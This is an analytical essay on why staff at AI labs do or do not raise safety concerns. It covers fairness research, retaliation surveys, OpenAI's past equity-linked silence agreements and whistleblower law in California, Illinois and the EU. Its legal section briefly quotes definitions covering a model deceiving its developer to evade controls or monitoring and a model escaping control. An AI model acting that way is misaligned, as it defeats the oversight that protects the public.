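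The stories in Soni's experiment varied more than fairness. The procedural story is about anonymity, the interactional one is about whether a supervisor punishes or rewards people who report, and the distributive one is about whether reporting achieves anything. A trainee who cared only about his own safety would respond to the first two in the same way as one who cared about justice. *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, a survey of 122 auditors, shows that much of the effect could come from risk. Auditors were significantly less willing to report when they had to disclose their identity, and a promise to protect their identity worked about as well as anonymity. Soni's experiment therefore supports the view that risk and futility matter, but it is weaker evidence that fairness adds something to them. Every participant also saw all six versions, so many of them could probably guess what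 the study was about.

*Walking the talk* (2019) comes closer to testing how fair treatment might affect reporting. Its 99 participants, who had varied accounting backgrounds, first said how they expected a company to handle reports of unethical conduct. They were less willing to report a fraud if management had reacted weakly to earlier reports, and a sense that the company had broken an unwritten promise accounted for at least part of the effect. Feeling betrayed involves more than expecting a report to achieve nothing. But the study did not measure fear of retaliation, so it could not compare the effect of that fear with the effect of feeling betrayed.

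The basic result has also appeared outside the United States and South Africa. In *Fraud and Whistleblowing Intention*, Rustiarini and Merawati found this result for all three kinds of justice among 124 accounting employees in Indonesia, with no difference between the public and private sectors.

The experiments are less clear about which kind of fairness matters most when a company is fair in one way and unfair in another. When Seifert's stories mixed fair and unfair elements, participants thought a report more likely if the wrongdoing had stopped. In another Indonesian experiment, Kurniawan, Utami and Pesudo (2018), in *Organizational Justice and Whistleblowing*, found that people still tended to report a fraud when the procedure was unfair but the outcome was fair. People apparently tolerate a poor process if it works, which is discouraging for a lab that hopes courtesy will make up for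 refusals. But a company that leaves a fraud in place is plainly in the wrong, whereas the head of testing may be right about day six. Joan has no rule to check his answer against, so she may have to judge it largely by how he reached it. Fair procedure could then matter more to her than it did to the accountants.

### What people say they would do and what they do

All of these experiments record what people say they or a fictional employee would do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. It found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly correlated with the intention to report than with actual reporting. If the same is true of fairness, the experiments exaggerate its effect on whether people report.

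Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, criticises that comparison because it drew on studies with different designs and lacked data on several factors for one group or the other. Oelrich instead surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia in 2017, using near-identical questions for both groups. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and they said whether they had reported it. The rest said how likely they would be to report one. Their answers averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Of those who had suspected a crime, a little over 40% had reported it, which gives an average of 2.70 if silence counts as 1 and a report as 5.

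Much the same factors mattered in both groups, but fear of retaliation had a coefficient of −0.32 for real decisions and only −0.08 for hypothetical ones. Compliance measures, such as training and a code of conduct, had coefficients of 0.59 and 0.30. Some of the difference arises because a real decision could score only 1 or 5, which spread the scores out more and made the coefficients larger. Dividing each coefficient by the standard deviation of the answers gives −0.16 and −0.07 for fear, and 0.30 and 0.26 for compliance measures. The coefficient for fear is still about twice as large for real decisions, but the gap for compliance measures almost disappears.

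Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that predictors of reporting weaken in real decisions, whereas Oelrich found that fear gets stronger. Both findings are reasons to distrust a staff survey in which most people say they would report a serious problem. Fewer will report one than say they will, and staff may underestimate how much fear will affect their decision.

Oelrich's fear scale partly measures justice, although the study was not designed to. Two of its three questions were about whether people feared that the company would not investigate thoroughly and whether they doubted that it would keep their identity confidential. This is some evidence from real workplaces that people who expect a poor process keep quiet. But the scale does not separate expecting a poor process from fearing punishment, and people answered after they had made their decision, when those who had stayed silent had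 a reason to justify themselves.

In older field studies, fairness played a smaller part in actual reporting than in intentions to report. *Peer reporting of unethical behavior* (Victor, Trevino and Shapiro, 1993) surveyed fast-food workers about colleagues who stole. Workers who saw procedures as fair were more inclined to report a theft. Actual reports were linked to that inclination and to retributive justice, meaning whether offenders get the punishment they deserve. Joan doesn't want anyone punished, so the link to retributive justice has little bearing on her.

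Miceli, Near and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting employee reactions to perceived organizational wrongdoing*, surveyed more than 3,000 people in American organisations. Those who had seen wrongdoing tended to rate the reporting channels as less fair. This makes surveys on the subject harder to interpret, because a low opinion of the channels may be a result of what people have seen at work as well as a cause of their silence. The predictors of actual reporting that the researchers highlight are strong evidence, leverage in the situation, a proactive personality and co-workers who do not dismiss the person's view. An earlier study of nearly 8,600 employees, Miceli and Near (1985), *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, also found that people who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and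 they had convincing evidence. Even if a lab treated Joan fairly, she might still hesitate to report because her only evidence is a rising curve.

Colleagues can matter as much as managers. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes an experiment in which participants saw instant messages from co-workers who supported or opposed unethical conduct. When the researchers later asked whether any issues had come up, 47% of participants reported the conduct. An ethical supervisor was not enough if co-workers did not set the same example. A fair head of testing may therefore make little difference to Joan if the rest of her team thinks she is holding up the launch.

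Whether the company keeps its promises also seems to matter. Treviño and Weaver (2001), in *Organizational Justice and Ethics Program "Follow-Through"*, found that employees of four large corporations were more willing to report problems if they thought the company was generally fair and followed through on its ethics programme. The effect of the ethics programme also depended on how fair employees thought the company was in other respects. On this evidence, a reporting policy borrowed from another lab might work less well at a company whose staff think promotions and project assignments are unfair.

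*Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* (Near, Dworkin and Miceli, 1993) reviewed three sets of studies. One followed federal employees before and after a change in the law, another compared American states with and without whistleblower statutes, and the third looked at people whose jobs required them to report. Legal sanctions had done little to encourage whistleblowing. Formal procedures that organisations designed for themselves did somewhat better, both for the people who reported and for the organisations. The paper used theories of power and justice to explain this difference, so it supports the value of internal procedures more directly than it supports any explanation of why they work.

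A better study would measure how fair employees think their company is, then track whether those who later come across a serious problem report it. Oelrich surveyed people only once, and found only a handful of studies that measured actual whistleblowing.

### When the company says no

Surveying people who have already reported something can show more directly how a refusal affects them. The Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice* (2013) surveyed 612 people who had used hotlines at five companies and whose cases had been closed. The companies supplied data on many of the cases, including whether investigators had substantiated the report. Investigators fully substantiated 21% of the reports, partly substantiated 12%, dismissed 38%, and passed the rest to human resources or lawyers.

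Perceived fairness of the procedure predicted people's acceptance of the result more strongly than whether they saw the result as favourable. Fairness had a standardised coefficient of 0.49, so a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of about half a standard deviation in acceptance. The coefficient for a favourable result was 0.35. Whether investigators had substantiated the report had almost no effect (−0.01). Fairness also had a larger coefficient than a favourable result among people whose reports investigators had not substantiated (0.46 against 0.33) and among the 45% who knew nothing about the outcome (0.51 against 0.25).

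The relative importance of fairness and outcome depended on the subject. For work policy, such as pay and leave, fairness had a coefficient of 0.57 and a favourable outcome only 0.16. For violence, harassment and discrimination, the outcome mattered slightly more, at 0.47 against 0.43 for fairness. The researchers suggest that outcomes weigh more when someone feels personally threatened. Joan's concern is like a policy dispute in that it doesn't threaten her in particular, but she believes that a wrong answer could get people killed. The more seriously she takes that possibility, the less likely a fair process is to satisfy her.

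The people in this survey were also very unlike AI researchers. More than half earned under $20,000 a year, and most of the complaints were about their own jobs or conflicts with people at work. Only 13% of those who first showed interest completed the survey, and the researchers thought dissatisfied people were more likely to finish it. The same people rated both the fairness of the process and their acceptance of the result, and someone angry about one will probably rate the other lower too.

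The survey supports more than one explanation of why fairness matters. People who thought the process was fair were more committed to the company (0.29, against 0.13 for a favourable outcome), as one would expect if fair treatment makes people identify with the company. They also had a better opinion of its ethical climate, which the researchers measured partly with questions about futility, asking whether people had given up making suggestions and whether trying to change things was more trouble than it was worth. So a fair hearing may protect people's belief that reporting is worthwhile even after a disappointing result, although the survey did not track whether anyone reported again.

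### Can a fair procedure pacify staff and leave the hazard in place?

Employees' acceptance had almost nothing to do with whether investigators found that they were right (the coefficient was −0.01). A lab could therefore, in principle, hear every concern courteously and keep its employees' good opinion without fixing any of the hazards they reported.

The Ethics Resource Center's measure of acceptance also combines whether people would report a similar issue in future with whether they would appeal or take the dispute outside the company. A safety programme should keep the two separate. A lab should want people to report future issues and, if Joan is right about the test, it should also want her to appeal. A process that makes her more willing to report next month but less willing to press her case this week could make the lab less safe, since the release is only days away.

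Many of the hotline users dropped the matter while still dissatisfied. About two thirds were generally unwilling to accept the outcome, but only 39% of those said they would pursue the matter further inside the company, and 31% said they would consider going outside it. The researchers acknowledge that some may have given up.

The objection has limits. Joan may be wrong, and if so it is good that a fair hearing leads her to drop the matter. The hotline users also didn't seem easy to placate with just a hearing. When the researchers examined what made a procedure seem fair, the quality of the decision-making had the largest coefficient (0.45), followed by trust in the investigators' motives (0.29) and courtesy and respect (0.20). The chance to have a say had a coefficient of −0.01 after adjusting for the other factors. In the 1990 experiment, by contrast, students valued having a say even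 when it came too late to matter, perhaps because they had little else to judge the procedure by.

AI lab employees can often judge for themselves how good a decision was. Joan has seen the scores and would notice if the reviewer's reasons ignored them. She would be much easier to pacify about something she can't inspect, such as whether the lab has secured the model against theft.

Some of Leventhal's criteria also do more than others to catch errors. Accuracy, freedom from bias and correctability all help, but a process can be consistent and courteous and still be wrong every time. The Ethics Resource Center's checklist for a just process covers being neutral, consistent and respectful and explaining the result from the facts, but it has no item for appeals or reopening a case. A lab that followed it closely could still leave Joan with no way to challenge a mistake.

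To guard against this, the head of testing could tell Joan that his refusal stands unless a further run with her team's best prompts takes the score above a stated level before launch, and that someone other than him will check the result. The lab could also record the concerns it rejects and check after each release how many were right, which it can't learn by surveying people about how fairly they feel treated.

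## What do AI workers fear, and how well founded is the fear?

Before Joan presses her case, she has to guess how likely retaliation is and how much it would hurt her (q and R in the decision rule). The direct evidence from AI labs is some interviews and one weak survey. Much larger surveys cover other workplaces, but the retaliation rates they report range from 8% to almost half, partly because their questions and respondents differ.

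### What lab staff say

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed current and former employees of the leading labs. According to *Call on AI Companies*, many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One knew little about the procedures and said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". For example, Joan's next project might go to somebody else, or she might not be invited to the meeting to plan the next round of tests, and she could never prove that her question about day six was the reason.

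AIWI does not say how many interviews it conducted, and it used these quotations in a campaign to make companies publish their policies. The quotations show that some insiders have such fears, but not how many.

Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a March 2024 report to the US State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) cites one of the report's authors, who said that many of those who had shared concerns privately also thought they would probably lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Only some of the 200 worked at labs, and the interviews took place before California passed SB 53, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But the fear probably hasn't gone away, because no law can make executives keep listening to an employee who has gone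 public.

In a Movchan Agency survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%).

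The 82% is weak evidence about safety at the labs. It includes anyone who kept quiet about an exaggerated accuracy claim, and "AI workers" may cover many people who have never worked at a company like Joan's. The employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned punishment as a reason for silence less often than a bad label or a damaged relationship. AI workers may fear punishment more because they have more money at stake, but the two studies did not ask the same question.

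To get better data, AIWI developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns they could raise, what stops them from doing so and which channels they would use. To filter out impostors, it includes questions about small details that only insiders would know. AIWI had apparently not published any results by early December 2026.

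### What engineers and ethics staff say

Researchers have studied the wider technology industry more closely. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) recruited software engineers through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, and asked them whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on. They received 115 answers and interviewed 21 respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

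Employers' responses depended partly on how much of the company's plans a concern challenged. One engineer reported a possible safety error in software for construction cranes. After several accidents in the industry, everyone wanted the simulations to be right, so the company investigated and found a data entry mistake. The same engineer later objected to a feature that would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Joan's concern falls between the two. The head of testing presumably wants accurate results, but he may not want to delay the release.

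Even people who bluntly refused were not always punished. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wouldn't do it. Management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another interviewee had a contract that protected him from dismissal, but his director warned him that "the aid sector is small" and that his career in it was more or less over. Some interviewees suffered without any retaliation. The man who objected to the insurance feature was once so distressed by what his job required that he vomited in the car park before work.

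People whose job is to raise ethical problems can also find it risky to do so. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but the companies judged and promoted people on launches and on measures such as revenue or user numbers, which ethics work could seldom improve. One interviewee said that "putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do". Another, called Dave in the paper, had started his company's AI ethics work. Nobody had punished him, but he left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, and "there were really no protections in place for me". Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also more likely to feel that they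 had to speak.

Ali and colleagues also describe how frequent reorganisations break up the working relationships that ethics staff depend on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Joan could lose a sympathetic manager this way just when she needs one, even if nobody intends it.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a larger survey, of 421 developers, by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". The researchers suggest that resisting such work could be "career-limiting". Some of the 74% may have been afraid to refuse, but others may have seen nothing wrong with the feature.

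### Why these samples cannot give a rate

Nearly all of these people chose to take part, and those who choose to talk about raising concerns may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 have kept quiet about a safety concern out of fear. If 20% of those 200 answer a survey but only 5% of the other 800 do, the survey gets 40 answers from each group. Half of the respondents would then have kept quiet out of fear, compared with 20% of all employees.

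A survey can also underestimate how many employees are afraid. If only 2% of the frightened employees answer, against 10% of the rest, the survey gets 4 answers from frightened employees and 80 from the others, and the measured share of frightened employees is about 5% instead of the true 20%. Ali and colleagues saw signs of this. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 participants refused to be recorded.

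Widder and colleagues say their results cannot show how common any concern is. AIWI's interviews cannot show this either, and neither will its survey, however well it screens out impostors. These sources can still describe what people fear and how the harm might come about.

### How often employers retaliate

Most of the large surveys come from two American bodies. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) asks employees in many industries about misconduct at work. Its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) gives figures for the United States, and Jaeger summarises later worldwide figures. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveys federal employees. Its reports include *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) and the later *Blowing the Whistle*. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* covers a further survey. The accounting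 and consulting firm EY's *Global Integrity Report* gives separate figures for employees and board members.

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched what had happened to each person. Their figures are ranges because public sources were not always conclusive.

| Source | Who it covers | What it measures | Result |
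|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1980 survey | Federal employees whom others had identified as the source of a report | What happened to them as a result | 55% said nothing; about 11% said they got credit |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 and 2010 surveys | Federal employees who felt others had identified them as the source | Threats or acts of reprisal, as they saw it | About a third, both times |
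| Whistleblowers Blog, on the 2010 and 2016 surveys | Federal employees in general | Reprisal for whistleblowing that they had experienced or witnessed | 8.1%, then 14.3% |
| ECI, United States | Employees who had reported misconduct | Retaliation they said they experienced | 22% in 2013, 44% in the 2018 report |
| Jaeger, on ECI's worldwide surveys | Employees who had reported misconduct | Retaliation they said they experienced | 46% in both 2020 and 2023 |
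| EY | Employees and board members | Retaliation they had suffered or seen | 16% of employees, four in ten board members |
| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers, 1978 to 2020 | Retaliation that public sources describe | 57–67% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The federal surveys of 2010 produced two figures, about a third and 8.1%, because different groups answered the questions. One set of questions asks employees in general what they have observed, and most of them have never reported anything, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices*. A poor sample does not explain the difference, since 41,680 people, 59% of those invited, answered the electronic version, according to the Board's *The Perceived Incidence of Prohibited Personnel Practices*.

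Imagine an agency with 1,000 employees. Sixty report wrongdoing, others learn the names of 30 of them, and ten of those 30 believe they suffered reprisal. Seven colleagues notice each case. The same ten cases then give three rates:

- 10 of the 30 identified reporters, or 33%
- 10 of all 60 reporters, or 17%
- 80 of the 1,000 employees (the ten and the 70 colleagues who noticed), or 8%

Joan should pay most attention to the first figure, because the head of testing would know who had questioned his decision. That figure happens to be close to the 30% invented for her starting case. EY's board members may have seen more retaliation than other employees simply because more reports reach them.

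The figures also combine harms of different severity. In Beri and Baker's sample, 27–37% of whistleblowers suffered harassment, 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly and 13–23% received death threats. Careers suffered in 43–57% of cases and improved in 17–30%. These were famous cases, and half of the people went outside the organisation with their first report, so Joan's question to the head of testing should carry much less risk. Even in this group, most people kept their jobs, which fits the AIWI interviewee's expectation of something subtler than dismissal.

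Most of the surveys record what people believe happened to them. The Merit Systems Protection Board warns of its own data that "we cannot use it to state what actually happened", as GovExec's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) reports. People who miss a promotion after reporting a problem may blame the report when the cause was a weaker year's work. They can also overlook subtle retaliation, such as a manager quietly leaving them off a project they never heard about.

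None of these figures has a comparison group. Suppose 33% of people who reported a problem later got a bad review or lost a good project, but so did 15% of colleagues who saw the same problem and kept quiet. If the two groups were otherwise alike, reporting would account for at most 18 of the 33 percentage points. A lab could make this comparison from its own records of who raised concerns and what happened to their pay and assignments afterwards. It would also have to identify the colleagues who kept quiet, perhaps by checking who worked on the same tests.

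Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. ECI's US retaliation rate doubled between 2013 and the 2018 report, but employers' behavior probably did not worsen that much in five years. The share of employees who reported the misconduct they saw had also reached a record 69%. If more people in hostile workplaces had started to report, the retaliation rate would have risen even if no manager behaved worse. ECI (2025) later found that US employees experienced less retaliation than in 2020 but were also less likely to report misconduct they saw. Workplaces may have become safer, or the people most at risk may have stopped reporting. A lab with no complaints of retaliation should consider the second possibility.

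An average is a poor guide to how any one manager will behave. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded in their 2005 analysis of whistleblowing studies that features of the setting might best predict retaliation. So Joan would learn more from asking what happened to the last person who challenged the head of testing than from any national survey. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, cites a 2025 survey in which 59% of those who would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Some of them may work for managers who would retaliate, so the figure is not evidence that people exaggerate the danger.

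### Equity and OpenAI's exit agreements

AI labs often pay employees partly in equity, a share in the company's value. The equity vests, or becomes the employee's, in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves usually loses whatever has not yet vested. Suppose Joan has $1 million still to vest and thinks reporting a concern carries a 5% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss is $50,000, not counting salary. She may dread dismissal more than that figure suggests, because she would lose the whole million if it happened. This can influence her decision to report even if the lab never threatens her.

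OpenAI used vested equity, which is pay that employees have already earned, to stop former employees from criticising the company. Senator Warren's office (2024) set out the history in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI routinely included non-disparagement clauses that forbade departing staff to criticise it "for the rest of their lives". Anyone who broke the promise would lose all their vested equity.

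Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign a promise to keep quiet when he left, risking about $2 million in vested equity. AIWI says this was 85% of his family's net worth at the time. His refusal left him free to describe the arrangement, which he did on the online forum LessWrong. For people in his position, fear of losing the money was entirely reasonable. The penalty was in a contract, so q in the decision rule no longer depended on a manager's mood, and R included years of past earnings.

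Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI announced that it would stop using and enforcing the clauses and sent former employees a memo releasing them. That should have removed the threat to Kokotajlo's equity as well. AIWI repeats a claim from LessWrong that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. This does not show that the others are still bound, because they may have been released without saying so publicly.

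The release did not settle every complaint. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements had broken federal law in several ways:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
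- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the financial rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

Because the agreements had to be kept secret, employees who had not yet signed one might have spent years earning equity without knowing that the company could later use it to silence them.

At the end of July, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, had informed them in May and again in July, and had updated the documents. It also said its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Warren's office asked for copies and asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement. If the agreement prevailed, the handbook would offer employees little reassurance.

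More recently, The Information described OpenAI's policy of tying vested equity to non-disparagement as removed. OpenAI also expanded its published policy on raising concerns in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive among the leading labs. On the company's account, departing employees can now criticise it and keep their vested equity. They still cannot freely publish what they learned there, because confidentiality duties are separate from non-disparagement terms. For example, a former employee could say that the company tests its models too briefly, but perhaps not share the internal data behind that claim.

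### Visas, references and access to models

Some employees could lose the right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs. An interviewee told Widder and colleagues that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a worker's stay in the United States to a job, must find another post quickly or leave, so they end up "taking whatever is available". A researcher on such a visa might therefore keep quiet about a concern that an equally worried American colleague would raise. Several engineers also said that having savings had made it easier to act, and one felt free to do so after receiving a life insurance payment.

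Joan also has few other places to work. Beri and Baker call the AI industry relatively tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to suffer socially as a result, though their evidence is mainly one former insider's description of San Francisco. Companies that compete so hard for staff seem unlikely to agree to blacklist someone, but a few managers who know one another could do much of the same damage in private conversations. AIWI reviewed six named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies and found mixed outcomes. Three founded organisations, one stayed with the employer, and one won in court but could not find work. Because AIWI chose cases that had become public, they are weak evidence of what would happen to an unknown researcher.

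Employees may also fear that the company will identify them. AIWI's list of cases from early 2026 includes a report that OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to information that had leaked to the press. A lab has good reason to trace leaks of dangerous material, but employees may doubt that it would use such a tool only for that. If Joan believes the company can search her messages, a promise of anonymity won't lower her q by much.

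Access to the models is harder to replace than a salary. Joan can study an unreleased model only while she works at the lab, and she needs the lab's computers to run her tests. A manager could take away her access to either without firing her. She might also lose her influence, as Gladstone's interviewees feared. These risks give people who care about safety an unusual reason to keep quiet, because they expect to do good by staying. If Joan thinks she could prevent a worse mistake next year, she may see losing her position as a loss for the public as well as for herself.

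That argument is sometimes correct. Joan might sensibly let a small dispute go to keep her credibility for a larger one. But because there is always a next model, she could use the same argument to stay silent every time. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what result would make her speak up regardless of the consequences for her, such as a biological risk score that is still rising when the lab stops testing the model.

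The most sought-after researchers have much less to fear. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also get favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to criticise company strategy online. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", and when one Anthropic researcher resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Yet OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

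A company that depends on a famous scientist will hesitate to punish him. It can replace Joan more easily, and a junior tester on a work visa more easily still, though either may be the one who sees the score rising. Open dissent from the best-known researchers is therefore weak evidence that the people who run the tests feel safe doing the same.

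## Whom and what does the law protect?

Joan might be able to sue if the head of testing took her off her project for asking about day six. Her chances would depend on what she had reported, whom she had told and which law governs her job. The newest American laws cover reports about breaches of a lab's own published rules and about the most extreme dangers. European law protects more people, but only if they report a breach of EU law.

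### California's SB 53

SB 53 added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. Its main provision, section 1107.1, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. By July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies governed by the new state and European laws.

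Under the statute, which the archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, these companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent them. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
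- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Joan almost certainly qualifies, because she tests whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Her employer would also struggle to argue that she was only doing her job, since the section protects people because of their job. It is less clear which other employees qualify. LawAI thinks a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The section does not cover contractors, although labs often use them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments to the bill.

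SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that the developer has broken the law's rules, or that its activities put the public in "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists, so she keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

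- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form and lawful federal government activity. LawAI notes that the definition also excludes human-directed cyberattacks of any size and a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents. Joan's concern fits the definition better than most, because a biological weapon could easily harm more than 50 people.

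California's statute uses critical safety incidents to define who is covered, and a covered employee can report a danger before anybody is hurt. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is therefore mistaken in objecting that employees have to wait for such an incident before they can report. Luskin's objection to the 50-person threshold is stronger, because nobody can calculate how many people a new kind of model might harm.

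A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside experts, and Luskin and LawAI doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

All other employees have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate it. SB 53 made this law much more useful at AI labs by requiring "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow their own safety frameworks and barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee of a large developer can therefore report a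 broken framework commitment as a breach of state law.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

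The monthly update should make it harder for a lab to ignore a report, but the statute sets no deadline for resolving one. The rules would allow Joan's lab to release its model in nine days, send her first update three weeks later and tell the board the month after that.

Anonymity may not last either. LawAI notes that nothing expressly bars a company from trying to identify the person who reported. Only a few people ran the tests with Joan, so a report about day six would narrow the search to her team. She can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but protection from retaliation also requires reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1.

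If Joan sued, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to what the lab did to her. The lab would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That burden of proof should help against the subtle retaliation that lab staff told the AI Whistleblower Initiative they feared, such as a reassignment, for which a manager can nearly always find some reason. A court can also order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten Joan's colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order.

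The financial remedies and penalties are weaker. A successful plaintiff can recover her lawyers' fees, and LawAI believes she could also get damages under existing law. Luskin expects long disputes over this because SB 53 does not mention back pay or compensatory damages. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework but, according to LawAI, only $10,000 for retaliating against the employee who reported the breach. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

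Staff on government projects may also have less protection, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

### Illinois's SB 315

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that its safety framework and audit duties begin a year after that. During 2027, a lab that breaks its framework may therefore not be violating the act, but it probably would be if it falsely claimed to have followed the framework.

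The whistleblower section of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But it omits the clauses on lawyers' fees, the burden of proof and court orders, and under another section the act creates no private right to sue. An employee who suffered retaliation would probably have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

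That older act is in some ways better for lab staff than SB 53. It protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", and it sets no minimum number of victims. The employee can tell a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member.

From January, the general act will also protect an employee who in good faith discloses "any violation" of the new law. The clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR suggests it may protect disclosure to the press or the public, which SB 53 does not.

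### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers that the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that its AI Office started enforcing the Act the same day. Before then, the Commission had warned that the whistleblower protection would not apply automatically, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Koivula and Koch expected that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their national whistleblower laws, so protection may still vary by country.

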